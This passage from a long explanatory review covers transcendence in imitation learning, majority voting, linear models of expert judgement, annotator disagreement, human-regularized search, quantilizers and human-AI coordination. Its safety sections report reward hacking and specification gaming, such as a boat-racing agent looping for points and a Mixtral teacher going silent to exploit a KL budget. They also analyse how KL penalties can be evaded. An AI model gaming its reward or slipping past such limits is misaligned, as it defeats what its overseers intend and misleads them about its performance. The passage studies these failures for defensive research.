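Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 version's average chance of winning after a move from 37.8% to 40.0%, according to Stockfish's evaluations. Most of this gain came from a small share of positions, and in some the chance rose by more than five percentage points. This fits how weaker players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, a vote removes most of these blunders.

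The researchers suggest that the 1500 version failed because its data was less diverse. They argue that a player rated 1000 may be like a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not like a noisy player rated 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating limits. But this comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

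None of the three versions played far above 1500, so another possible explanation is that a network of this size can't play better without being given the board position. *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a newer chess model, reports match results that count against this. The new model scored 89% against the version of ChessFormer trained on players up to 1500, but only 72% against Chess-GPT, a network of the same size that also receives games as characters. These scores put Chess-GPT about 200 rating points above that version of ChessFormer, so size and input format alone don't seem to explain ChessFormer's limit.

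Other chess models show the same pattern. Playing its top choice makes Maia much stronger than the 1100-rated players it copies, but Allie, playing the same way, was weaker than its 2500-rated opponents. Voting in this way seems to help most where players' errors are frequent and varied.

### Independent errors and shared ones

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the effect with simulated experts whose errors they could control. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, and gave each expert a fixed share of true facts and random false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text generated from the experts' beliefs.

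With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its top choice. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The top choice can be right this often because the right answer only needs more votes than any single wrong answer, and about 20 experts agree on the right answer to each question while the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones.

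A model can also beat its sources without a lower temperature if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the training text in their own field. A model that samples is then right 82% of the time on legal questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and likewise on cryptography. Each expert alone averages 50% across the two fields. This doesn't contradict the proof in *Transcendence*, which assumes that everyone is equally likely to supply any given example.

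In their first experiment, Abreu and colleagues made their experts' false beliefs independent, but they point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Chess players do too. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's top choice is a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. In all of them, lowering the temperature at the lowest setting makes the blunder more frequent. They chose the positions for this property, so the number doesn't show how often a vote fails in ordinary games.

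The model still has the information it needs to play better. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from its internal activity with about 96% accuracy on average, and almost equally well at every rating setting. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer to choose the best move, the model's success rate at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. No temperature setting could have done this, because temperature never changes which move ranks first. Removing a shared error requires an outside standard, such as an explicit objective to win.

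### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

Psychologists found a similar effect decades earlier. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist saw a patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced the psychologist's own ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared how well the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions correlated with the diagnoses.

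| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the psychologists' average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Goldberg found that 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists whose judgments they modeled. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

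A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on another day, but a formula always gives the same answer. Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings also removes this noise, along with individual quirks that cancel out. That may be why fitting a formula to the average rating brought no further gain. The average was still less accurate than the best psychologist, so it would not count as transcendence. It was also much less accurate than the formula fitted to the diagnoses, partly because the psychologists as a group gave some scores the wrong weight.

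The effect also appears outside clinical psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares judges in five studies with formulas fitted to their judgments. It also tests formulas that weight each factor randomly but in the right direction, and formulas that weight all factors equally. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
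|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The fitted formulas beat the judges every time, but formulas with random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, or better, in four of the five studies, so the judges' weights contributed little. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which factors matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the features the doctors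 had recorded did.

Later reviews confirm that formulas fitted to people's judgements usually predict outcomes better than the people do, though often by a small margin. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 task settings (249 in the version published in 2008). On average, people's judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and formulas fitted to those judgements had an estimated correlation of 0.64. The review may overstate the formulas' advantage because it calculated their accuracy rather than testing them on new cases.

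Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which people learned from feedback. The formulas outperformed people in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average advantage of 0.07 in correlation. The advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts. The 95% interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the evidence is also compatible with no gain over them.

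### What a formula loses

A formula discards everything in a judgement that its weighted sum can't express, including useful knowledge. Researchers separate the gain from the loss with an identity called the lens model equation:

judge's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

Accuracy here means correlation with the outcome. E is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, and S measures how closely the fitted formula reproduces the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it is positive if the judge knows something useful that the fitted formula omits. The fitted formula's accuracy is G × E.

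For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Multiplying by S gives 0.24, so departing from the formula lowered the psychologist's accuracy by 0.07. Knowledge outside the formula restored about 0.05, which left the psychologist slightly less accurate than the formula. With a C above about 0.13, the psychologist would have been more accurate.

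In the settings that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. They found that formulas had a smaller advantage over people with more experience, and over people who had to find or judge the relevant information for themselves. Some formulas were less accurate than the people whose judgments they were fitted to. In one study that Kaufmann and Wittmann reviewed, the gap was 0.14 to 0.17 for clinicians estimating patients' IQ from inkblot tests, but in another study of the same task, the formulas were more accurate by 0.05.

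A formula can also do worse than an expert because it is badly specified. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers used financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their formulas about 72%. Some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas beat their loan officers. A designer should therefore check whether a better formula would capture an expert's advantage before concluding that the expert knows something special.

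A formula fitted to judgements also keeps any bias that recurs in them. If the data include outcomes, noise can help to correct that bias. Suppose an employer wrongly regards graduates of one college as poor workers. If the employer never hires them, the records can't show how well they would have worked, but if it hires a few through inconsistency, their performance reveals the mistake. In Cowgill's (2019) model of this process, from *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, algorithms remove human bias only if the decisions they learn from are noisy enough. A designer who replaced each recorded decision with the employer's usual one would delete the exceptions that reveal the bias.

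### When disagreement is information

Majority voting treats every minority answer as an error, but people can also disagree because their values differ. Suppose 70% of annotators, the people who label training data, find each of 1,000 comments acceptable, while the other 30% find them all offensive. Majority voting would label all 1,000 comments acceptable, and a model trained on those labels would get no information about the objections.

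The same 70-30 split could come from annotators who each click the wrong button 30% of the time, in which case the majority label would be right. The vote counts are the same in both cases, but asking the same annotators again can show which case it is, because only careless annotators would often change their answers.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared training on majority labels with training on the full distribution of annotators' answers. They used three datasets with substantial disagreement. In one, annotators judged whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other two, they judged how polite a text is and what an unclear image shows. For each dataset, the researchers trained the same kind of small network both ways. They measured the gap between each network's probabilities and the annotators'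 answers as excess log loss, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Dataset | Annotators per item | Gap with majority labels | Gap with full distribution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| Unclear images | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but that figure is for images alone. The three reductions average about 20%. Training on the full distribution also made the models' uncertainty track human disagreement more closely. The accuracy of their top choices rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on relations between sentences and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. A designer who wants a single answer can therefore train on all the votes and take the top choice afterwards.

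Ordinary imitation learning preserves disagreement. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that training on one randomly drawn vote per item has, on average, the same objective as training on the full distribution of votes. Minority answers disappear only if someone replaces the votes with majority labels or lowers the temperature when using the model.

Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the correct target is the distribution of their answers. Their argument is more convincing for politeness than for images, because a blurred photograph of a cat shows a cat no matter how many people see a dog. A model of how people see should still reproduce those wrong answers, but a program meant to identify animals should not.

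Even the full distribution of labels doesn't show who disagrees with whom. If 30% of annotators object to each comment, they could be the same people every time or different people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) keeps this information by grouping annotators who tend to agree, modelling each group, and combining the groups' answers only at the final prediction. On several subjective language tasks, this method outperformed both majority labels and separate models of each annotator. Pooling votes within each group can reduce noise while keeping consistent differences between groups.

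## Improving on human behaviour while staying close to it

Voting can't remove a mistake that most people share. A program that pursues an explicit objective can avoid such mistakes, but it may also act in ways no person would. A compromise is to start from a faithful model of human behaviour and shift its probabilities a limited distance towards better actions.

### Why designers want a limit

A chess program's objective is easy to state, but for most other tasks designers have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program that learned a boat-racing game by maximizing its score. It drove in a small circle, hitting the same bonus repeatedly, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

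Proxies tend to be accurate for ordinary actions, because designers choose them with those actions in mind. A program that searches widely for the highest score is likely to find an unusual action that the proxy overrates. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a method that rewrote a language model's instructions to raise a flawed score generally increased reward hacking and lowered true performance.

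A program that stays close to human behaviour avoids many bad actions that its designer forgot to rule out. For example, people who race boats usually try to finish, so a program that imitates them closely will usually try to finish too.

### Human-regularized search

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combine a human model with a search for good actions. Their method for the board game Diplomacy approaches this rule:

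P(a) is proportional to p(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here p(a) is the human model's probability for action a, Q(a) is the action's estimated value, and λ (lambda) sets how closely the program follows human behaviour. Suppose people choose action A 60% of the time and action B 40% of the time, but A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.6. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.6 × 1.49 = 0.90 and 0.4 × 1.82 = 0.73, so the program chooses A about 55% of the time and B 45%. At λ = 0.1 the weights are 32.8 and 161.4, so it chooses A about 17% of the time and B 83%.

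B becomes more likely than A once λ falls below about 0.49, whereas lowering the temperature would only make A even more likely. If the human model gives every action the same probability, the rule reduces to noisy rationality with β = 1/λ. If the human model gives an action zero probability, the rule does too, whatever the value of λ.

The rule maximizes average value minus a penalty for departing from the human model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

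sum over all actions of P(a) × ln(P(a)/p(a))

The divergence has the same form as the excess log loss used to test human models, and it is measured in nats. In the example, moving to λ = 0.1 raises the average value from 0.48 to 0.57 and produces a divergence of 0.39 nats.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard tree search, which has a similar effect. They guided it with the Maia models in chess and a model of professional players in Go, and explored 50 steps per move. The table shows how often the top choice matched the human move.

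| Human model | No search | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull towards the human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, 1100-rated players | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia, 1500-rated players | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia, 1900-rated players | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Maia's creators had found that search made its predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the different result to their settings. The last column supports this explanation, since search lowered accuracy when the pull towards the human model was weak. The gain from search grew with the players' skill, as it later did in Matilda.

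Search also made the programs much stronger. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games at each setting between the versions with and without search. Some versions with search won more than 90% of their games and still predicted human moves better than those without it. The researchers did not test the programs against people, so the results don't show whether any version plays at the level of the people it predicts.

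### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, moving simultaneously. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages but still need each other's help. A program that learns only by playing against copies of itself may learn to cooperate in ways people don't. One such program, DORA, predicted just 29.1% of human orders.

Jacob and colleagues found that at λ = 0.1 their program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as high against six copies of the imitation model. With a weaker pull towards the human model (λ = 0.001), it predicted people less well, but it still predicted them better and scored more points than search with no pull.

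In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added this pull to training as well, so that their program, Diplodocus, learned from games against human-like versions of itself. During a game, it treats players as differing in how closely they follow the human model, with λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the opening turn, it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it predicts human-like play from others while mostly maximizing its own score.

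Two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs, DORA and BRBot, played in a tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each program played 50 of the 200 games, always against six people. The people knew that one opponent was a program but not which one, and they were paid by the hour, which gave them less reason to collude. The ranks below come from ratings of the 43 participants who played at least five games. With seven players in each game, an equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

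| Participant | Rank | Average score (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

Diplodocus-High learned with a stronger pull towards human play than Diplodocus-Low. BRBot learned to score as highly as possible against players who follow the imitation model exactly. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot therefore relies on blunders that the imitation model makes more often than people do.

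The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people or BRBot. But in games among programs, where the margins were only about one point, the two Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28%, while BRBot scored 18%. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which, and all chose a Diplodocus version as the strongest. Each also chose a Diplodocus version as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

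These results show that staying near human play can help a program succeed among people. They give little evidence about whether it also protects against a bad objective, because the programs pursued the game's actual score.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit designed for safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with a program that tries to make money on the stock market even if that causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the actions a person might take by their proxy score, keeps the best fraction q of them, and picks one at random in proportion to the human probabilities. For q = 0.1, a program can approximate this by drawing 1,000 actions from the human model and choosing one at random from the 100 with the highest scores.

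If people find the best move in a chess position 5% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 plays it half the time. At q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it always takes the highest-scoring action that people might take.

The safety guarantee takes two steps to derive. The kept actions have a total human probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them sum to 1. No action's probability can therefore exceed p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and harm is never negative, then:

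expected harm = sum of P(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (human model's expected harm)/q

If the human model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes one at most once in 1,000. This bound holds even if the harmful action has the highest proxy score, in which case a program that maximizes the proxy would take it every time. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

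The rule for human-regularized search gives a looser guarantee than a quantilizer does. If values lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the rule can multiply an action's probability by up to e^10, or about 22,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never multiplies it by more than 10, whatever the action's proxy score.

Carey shows how to weigh the benefit against the risk when the proxy can overrate actions but never underrate them. If human behaviour loses at most k on average through things the proxy ignores, the quantilizer's true average score is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. The table uses invented scores and k = 0.2.

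| q | Average proxy score | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 20 | −3 |

Under this condition, no other method using the same information has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. When the proxy can also underrate actions, a quantilizer may lose unmeasured benefits that people provide, and pure imitation can have the better guarantee.

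Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a program that maximized this reward fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizing program on all three tasks, but one clearly did better than imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of those was the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded attempts, so they only approximated the behaviour the theory describes.

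### What the guarantee allows

The guarantee limits harm only relative to what people do. If people do something harmful 10% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do it every time. A program that copies people also keeps any bad habit that the proxy doesn't penalize. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves a version of this for the exponential rule, which keeps honest and cheating answers in their original proportions if they earn the same reward. If 5% of the answers that earn full reward are cheating answers before training, 5% still are afterwards, no matter how small λ is.

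Long sequences of actions can weaken the guarantee. Suppose harm occurs only when someone makes one combination of ten choices, and people make each of those choices half the time. People then cause the harm once in 1,024 sequences. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.5 to each choice separately may cause it every time. If it instead ranks whole sequences and keeps the best half, it causes the harm at most once in 512. This is safer but leaves less room to improve on human behaviour, because the factor of 1/q applies once to the whole sequence rather than once to each choice.

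*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to calculate what they should do. It assumes that the harms from separate decisions are independent, which excludes harms that arise only from a combination of decisions.

Closeness to human behaviour is also an imperfect measure of safety. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different remedy for reward hacking, argues that distance from a safe starting policy is unrelated to risk. For example, a careless payment may be ruinous even though it is close to what people do, and a letter may be harmless despite a style far from what people write. A quantilizer avoids measuring this distance, but its designer still has to decide how good an action must be.

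### When the human model is wrong

A quantilizer limits harm relative to the human model it uses, which may differ from real people. If people take a harmful action once in a million times but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take it once in 1,000 times, which is 1,000 times as often as people do. Training does little to prevent this error, because log loss barely penalizes a model for giving a small probability to something people never do, although it heavily penalizes ruling out something they do.

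Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that better imitation may not solve the problem. They consider an ideal imitator that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the person's past behaviour and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. For each hypothesis about the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the person will maximize the proxy. Both fit the past behaviour equally well, so a careful imitator can't rule out the switch.

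If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of roughly one in 2^20, or one in a million. A program with a KL penalty can then wait for the event and maximize the proxy from that point on, for a total penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data would help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

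The researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. A program based on Mixtral played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5 out of 1. The researchers limited the teacher's divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

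With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then stayed silent too. The teacher used most of its budget to start this pattern, after which staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats, it only partly succeeded. Ten nats is enough to always do something that the model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often.

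GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rated conversations with the original Mixtral teacher above those with the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not bring the teacher's behaviour closer to Mixtral's. Developers who check only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour. The experiment is small, but it shows that a program can exploit a simple behaviour that a human model doesn't rule out. It doesn't show a program waiting for an unprecedented event.

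Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 4% and 0.01%, the imitator uses 0.01%. The imitator's probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, so a system that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the person. Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently.

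### Rare errors with enormous rewards

KL penalties can fail even when the human model is perfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find that when a proxy is the sum of true value and an error, the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of an error above t. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million actions. A program that raises their frequency to 1% adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward while diverging from the human model by only 0.08 nats. It can gain the same 10 points with a divergence of 0.00015 nats by making errors above a million occur once in 100,000 actions. The program can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying almost identical to the human model and becoming no more useful.

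If errors are instead light-tailed, with a chance of e^(−t) of exceeding t, making errors above 1,000 occur 1% of the time takes about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true value has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. They tested two reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate an answer, and the rewards looked light-tailed. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

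They also analyse a program that picks at random among actions whose proxy score is above some threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to what it was without a threshold. A quantilizer with a very small q would then take on more risk for almost no benefit.

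In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can penalize large increases in an action's probability more heavily. They prove that this keeps the expected proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, the proxy also tracked true reward more closely than it did under a KL penalty. The strictest measure in the family depends only on the largest factor by which any action's probability rises, and a quantilizer limits that factor to 1/q.

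### Correcting the objective

Designers can also make the proxy itself harder to exploit. Kwa and colleagues note that capping rewards prevents the failure they describe. Another option is a pessimistic reward model, which gives an answer a low score when its estimate is unreliable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with a pessimistic one.

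Pessimism can also help with best-of-N, where a program generates N answers and returns the highest-scoring one. This can multiply an answer's probability by at most N, so choosing the best of 10 has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-N is still open to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only for typical answers. The paper's method therefore subtracts points from answers that look unlike the model's usual ones.

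Developers can also ask experts to check the proxy, but a random sample of answers may miss its errors. If the proxy overrates answers that the original model gives once in 10,000 times, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, instead select answers that could become common after training. They first optimize the model against the uncorrected proxy, then sample its answers with extra weight on the rare ones. Experts grade this sample, and the developers correct the proxy before the final training.

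The method reduced reward hacking in experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while checking the original model's typical answers did not. The method's guarantee assumes that the proxy was already fairly close to the experts' judgement, which developers usually can't verify.

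## Working with, playing against and teaching people

The designer of a program that deals with people has to decide separately whether it should account for their mistakes and whether it should make mistakes itself. Both decisions depend on the program's role.

| Role | Should it expect human mistakes? | Should it make them? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner in a shared task | Yes | No |
| Opponent that only has to win | Optional | No |
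| Opponent for practice or fun | Optional | Yes |
| Tutor | Yes | No |
| Simulated pupil | Optional | Yes |

### Why a partner's mistakes are costly

Programs have reached expert level at games such as Go through self-play, or practising against copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this works less well for cooperation. In a contest, a program that plans for a perfect opponent picks the option with the best guaranteed result. In their example, that option guarantees 3 points and gives 7 if the opponent errs. In a shared task, a program that plans for a perfect partner picks the option that earns 8 points if both play their parts but only 1 if the partner errs.

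Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. To earn 20 points, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each of the five kitchens makes cooperation difficult in a different way. In one called Coordination Ring, the cooks block each other unless they move around the kitchen in the same direction.

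Self-play programs did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with anyone else. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that its self-play programs averaged 287 points in Coordination Ring, or about 14 soups, with the partner they had trained with. With partners from separate training runs, they averaged 41 points, or about two soups.

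Carroll and colleagues instead trained a program with a model of human play. They recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained an imitation model on half of the recordings to serve as the program's training partner. They trained a second imitation model on the other half to stand in for people in tests.

In a study with 60 people, the program trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play programs in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was statistically significant after the researchers removed games in which people made no effort to cooperate. With those games included, it still significantly outscored programs trained in a small group, but its advantage over ordinary self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Carroll and colleagues suggest that people partly made up for the self-play programs'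 faults by learning to work around them.

Human error was only part of the problem. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only the top one and waited for its soup while its human partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, it would move in only one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. Using the other pot or walking the other way isn't a mistake. The separately trained partners in Kang and colleagues' test were also as skilled as the original ones, so a program has to cope with unfamiliar habits as well as errors.

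### Practice partners without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, simulated both kinds of variation. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play programs separately so that they play differently. It saves a copy of each at the start of training, halfway through and at the end, which provides incompetent, mediocre and skilled partners. A new program then learns to play with all 96 copies.

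When a program trained by Fictitious Co-Play played with a model that imitates people, the pair served 10.6 soups per game. Without half-trained and untrained partners in its training, the figure fell to 4.7, although the program had still practised with 32 partners with different habits. Practice with weak partners therefore helped separately from practice with varied ones. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play outscored both self-play and training with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner.

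Human data may still be useful despite this result, because the losing imitation model had learned from only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a model that generates many different practice partners. Using this model improved results with real people, whether it had learned from simulated partners or from human games.

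Practising with weak partners also doesn't prepare a program for people who want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and is making tomato soup. A program trained with Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All of its practice partners had been trying to maximize the score, even if some did so badly.

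Another approach is to vary the kitchen. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained a single self-play program in a huge variety of kitchens. When paired with people, this program outscored programs trained with a population of partners. Kang and colleagues instead vary the partners by penalizing them for entering certain situations, such as standing in a particular place, so they have to find a roundabout way to make soup. The table gives the average scores of four methods when paired with separately trained partners.

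| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Varied kitchens | Penalized partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

When 40 people played with seven kinds of program, the method with penalized partners also scored highest in all five kitchens and led to the fewest collisions per soup. Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each kitchen, which may explain some of its lead.

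In the newest comparison, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a program in varied kitchens with varied partners, again including half-trained ones. They also trained it to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires predicting the partner's next move. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, it scored higher than five other methods, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not.

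This program adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, a pot holds two onions and a nearer pot holds one. With a skilled partner, the program usually adds its onion to the nearer pot and leaves the partner to bring the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the farther pot and finish that soup itself. A simple classifier could estimate a partner's skill from the program's internal activity, and the people it rated most skilled also reported the most experience with the game.

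Neither 2026 study compared its method with the other's or with a program trained with an imitation model of people, so it remains unclear how much good human data would add to the best simulated partners.

### Why a weaker engine can make a stronger team

A partner that allows for human mistakes may have to give up moves that would be best if it played alone. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, measured this in two kinds of team chess. In the tag-team format, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak player makes it, and they can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses a move for a piece of that type.

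The weak player on both teams was the Maia model trained on 1100-rated players. One team's strong player was Leela, with a rating of roughly 3050. For the other team, Hamade and colleagues built three strong players designed to work with Maia:

- Tree adds search to Maia, so it explores the moves that Maia considers likely.
- Expector simulates the next two turns for every possible result of the coin flips, using models of the other players, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
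- Attuned is a version of Leela that the researchers trained further on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table shows each one's score against Leela, with draws counting as half a win.

| Strong player | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, tag-team version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |

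All three beat Leela's team in both formats, although Leela easily beats them one on one. Being weaker than Leela isn't enough to win these games, since a second Maia in the strong player's role scored only 7.5% in the tag-team format.

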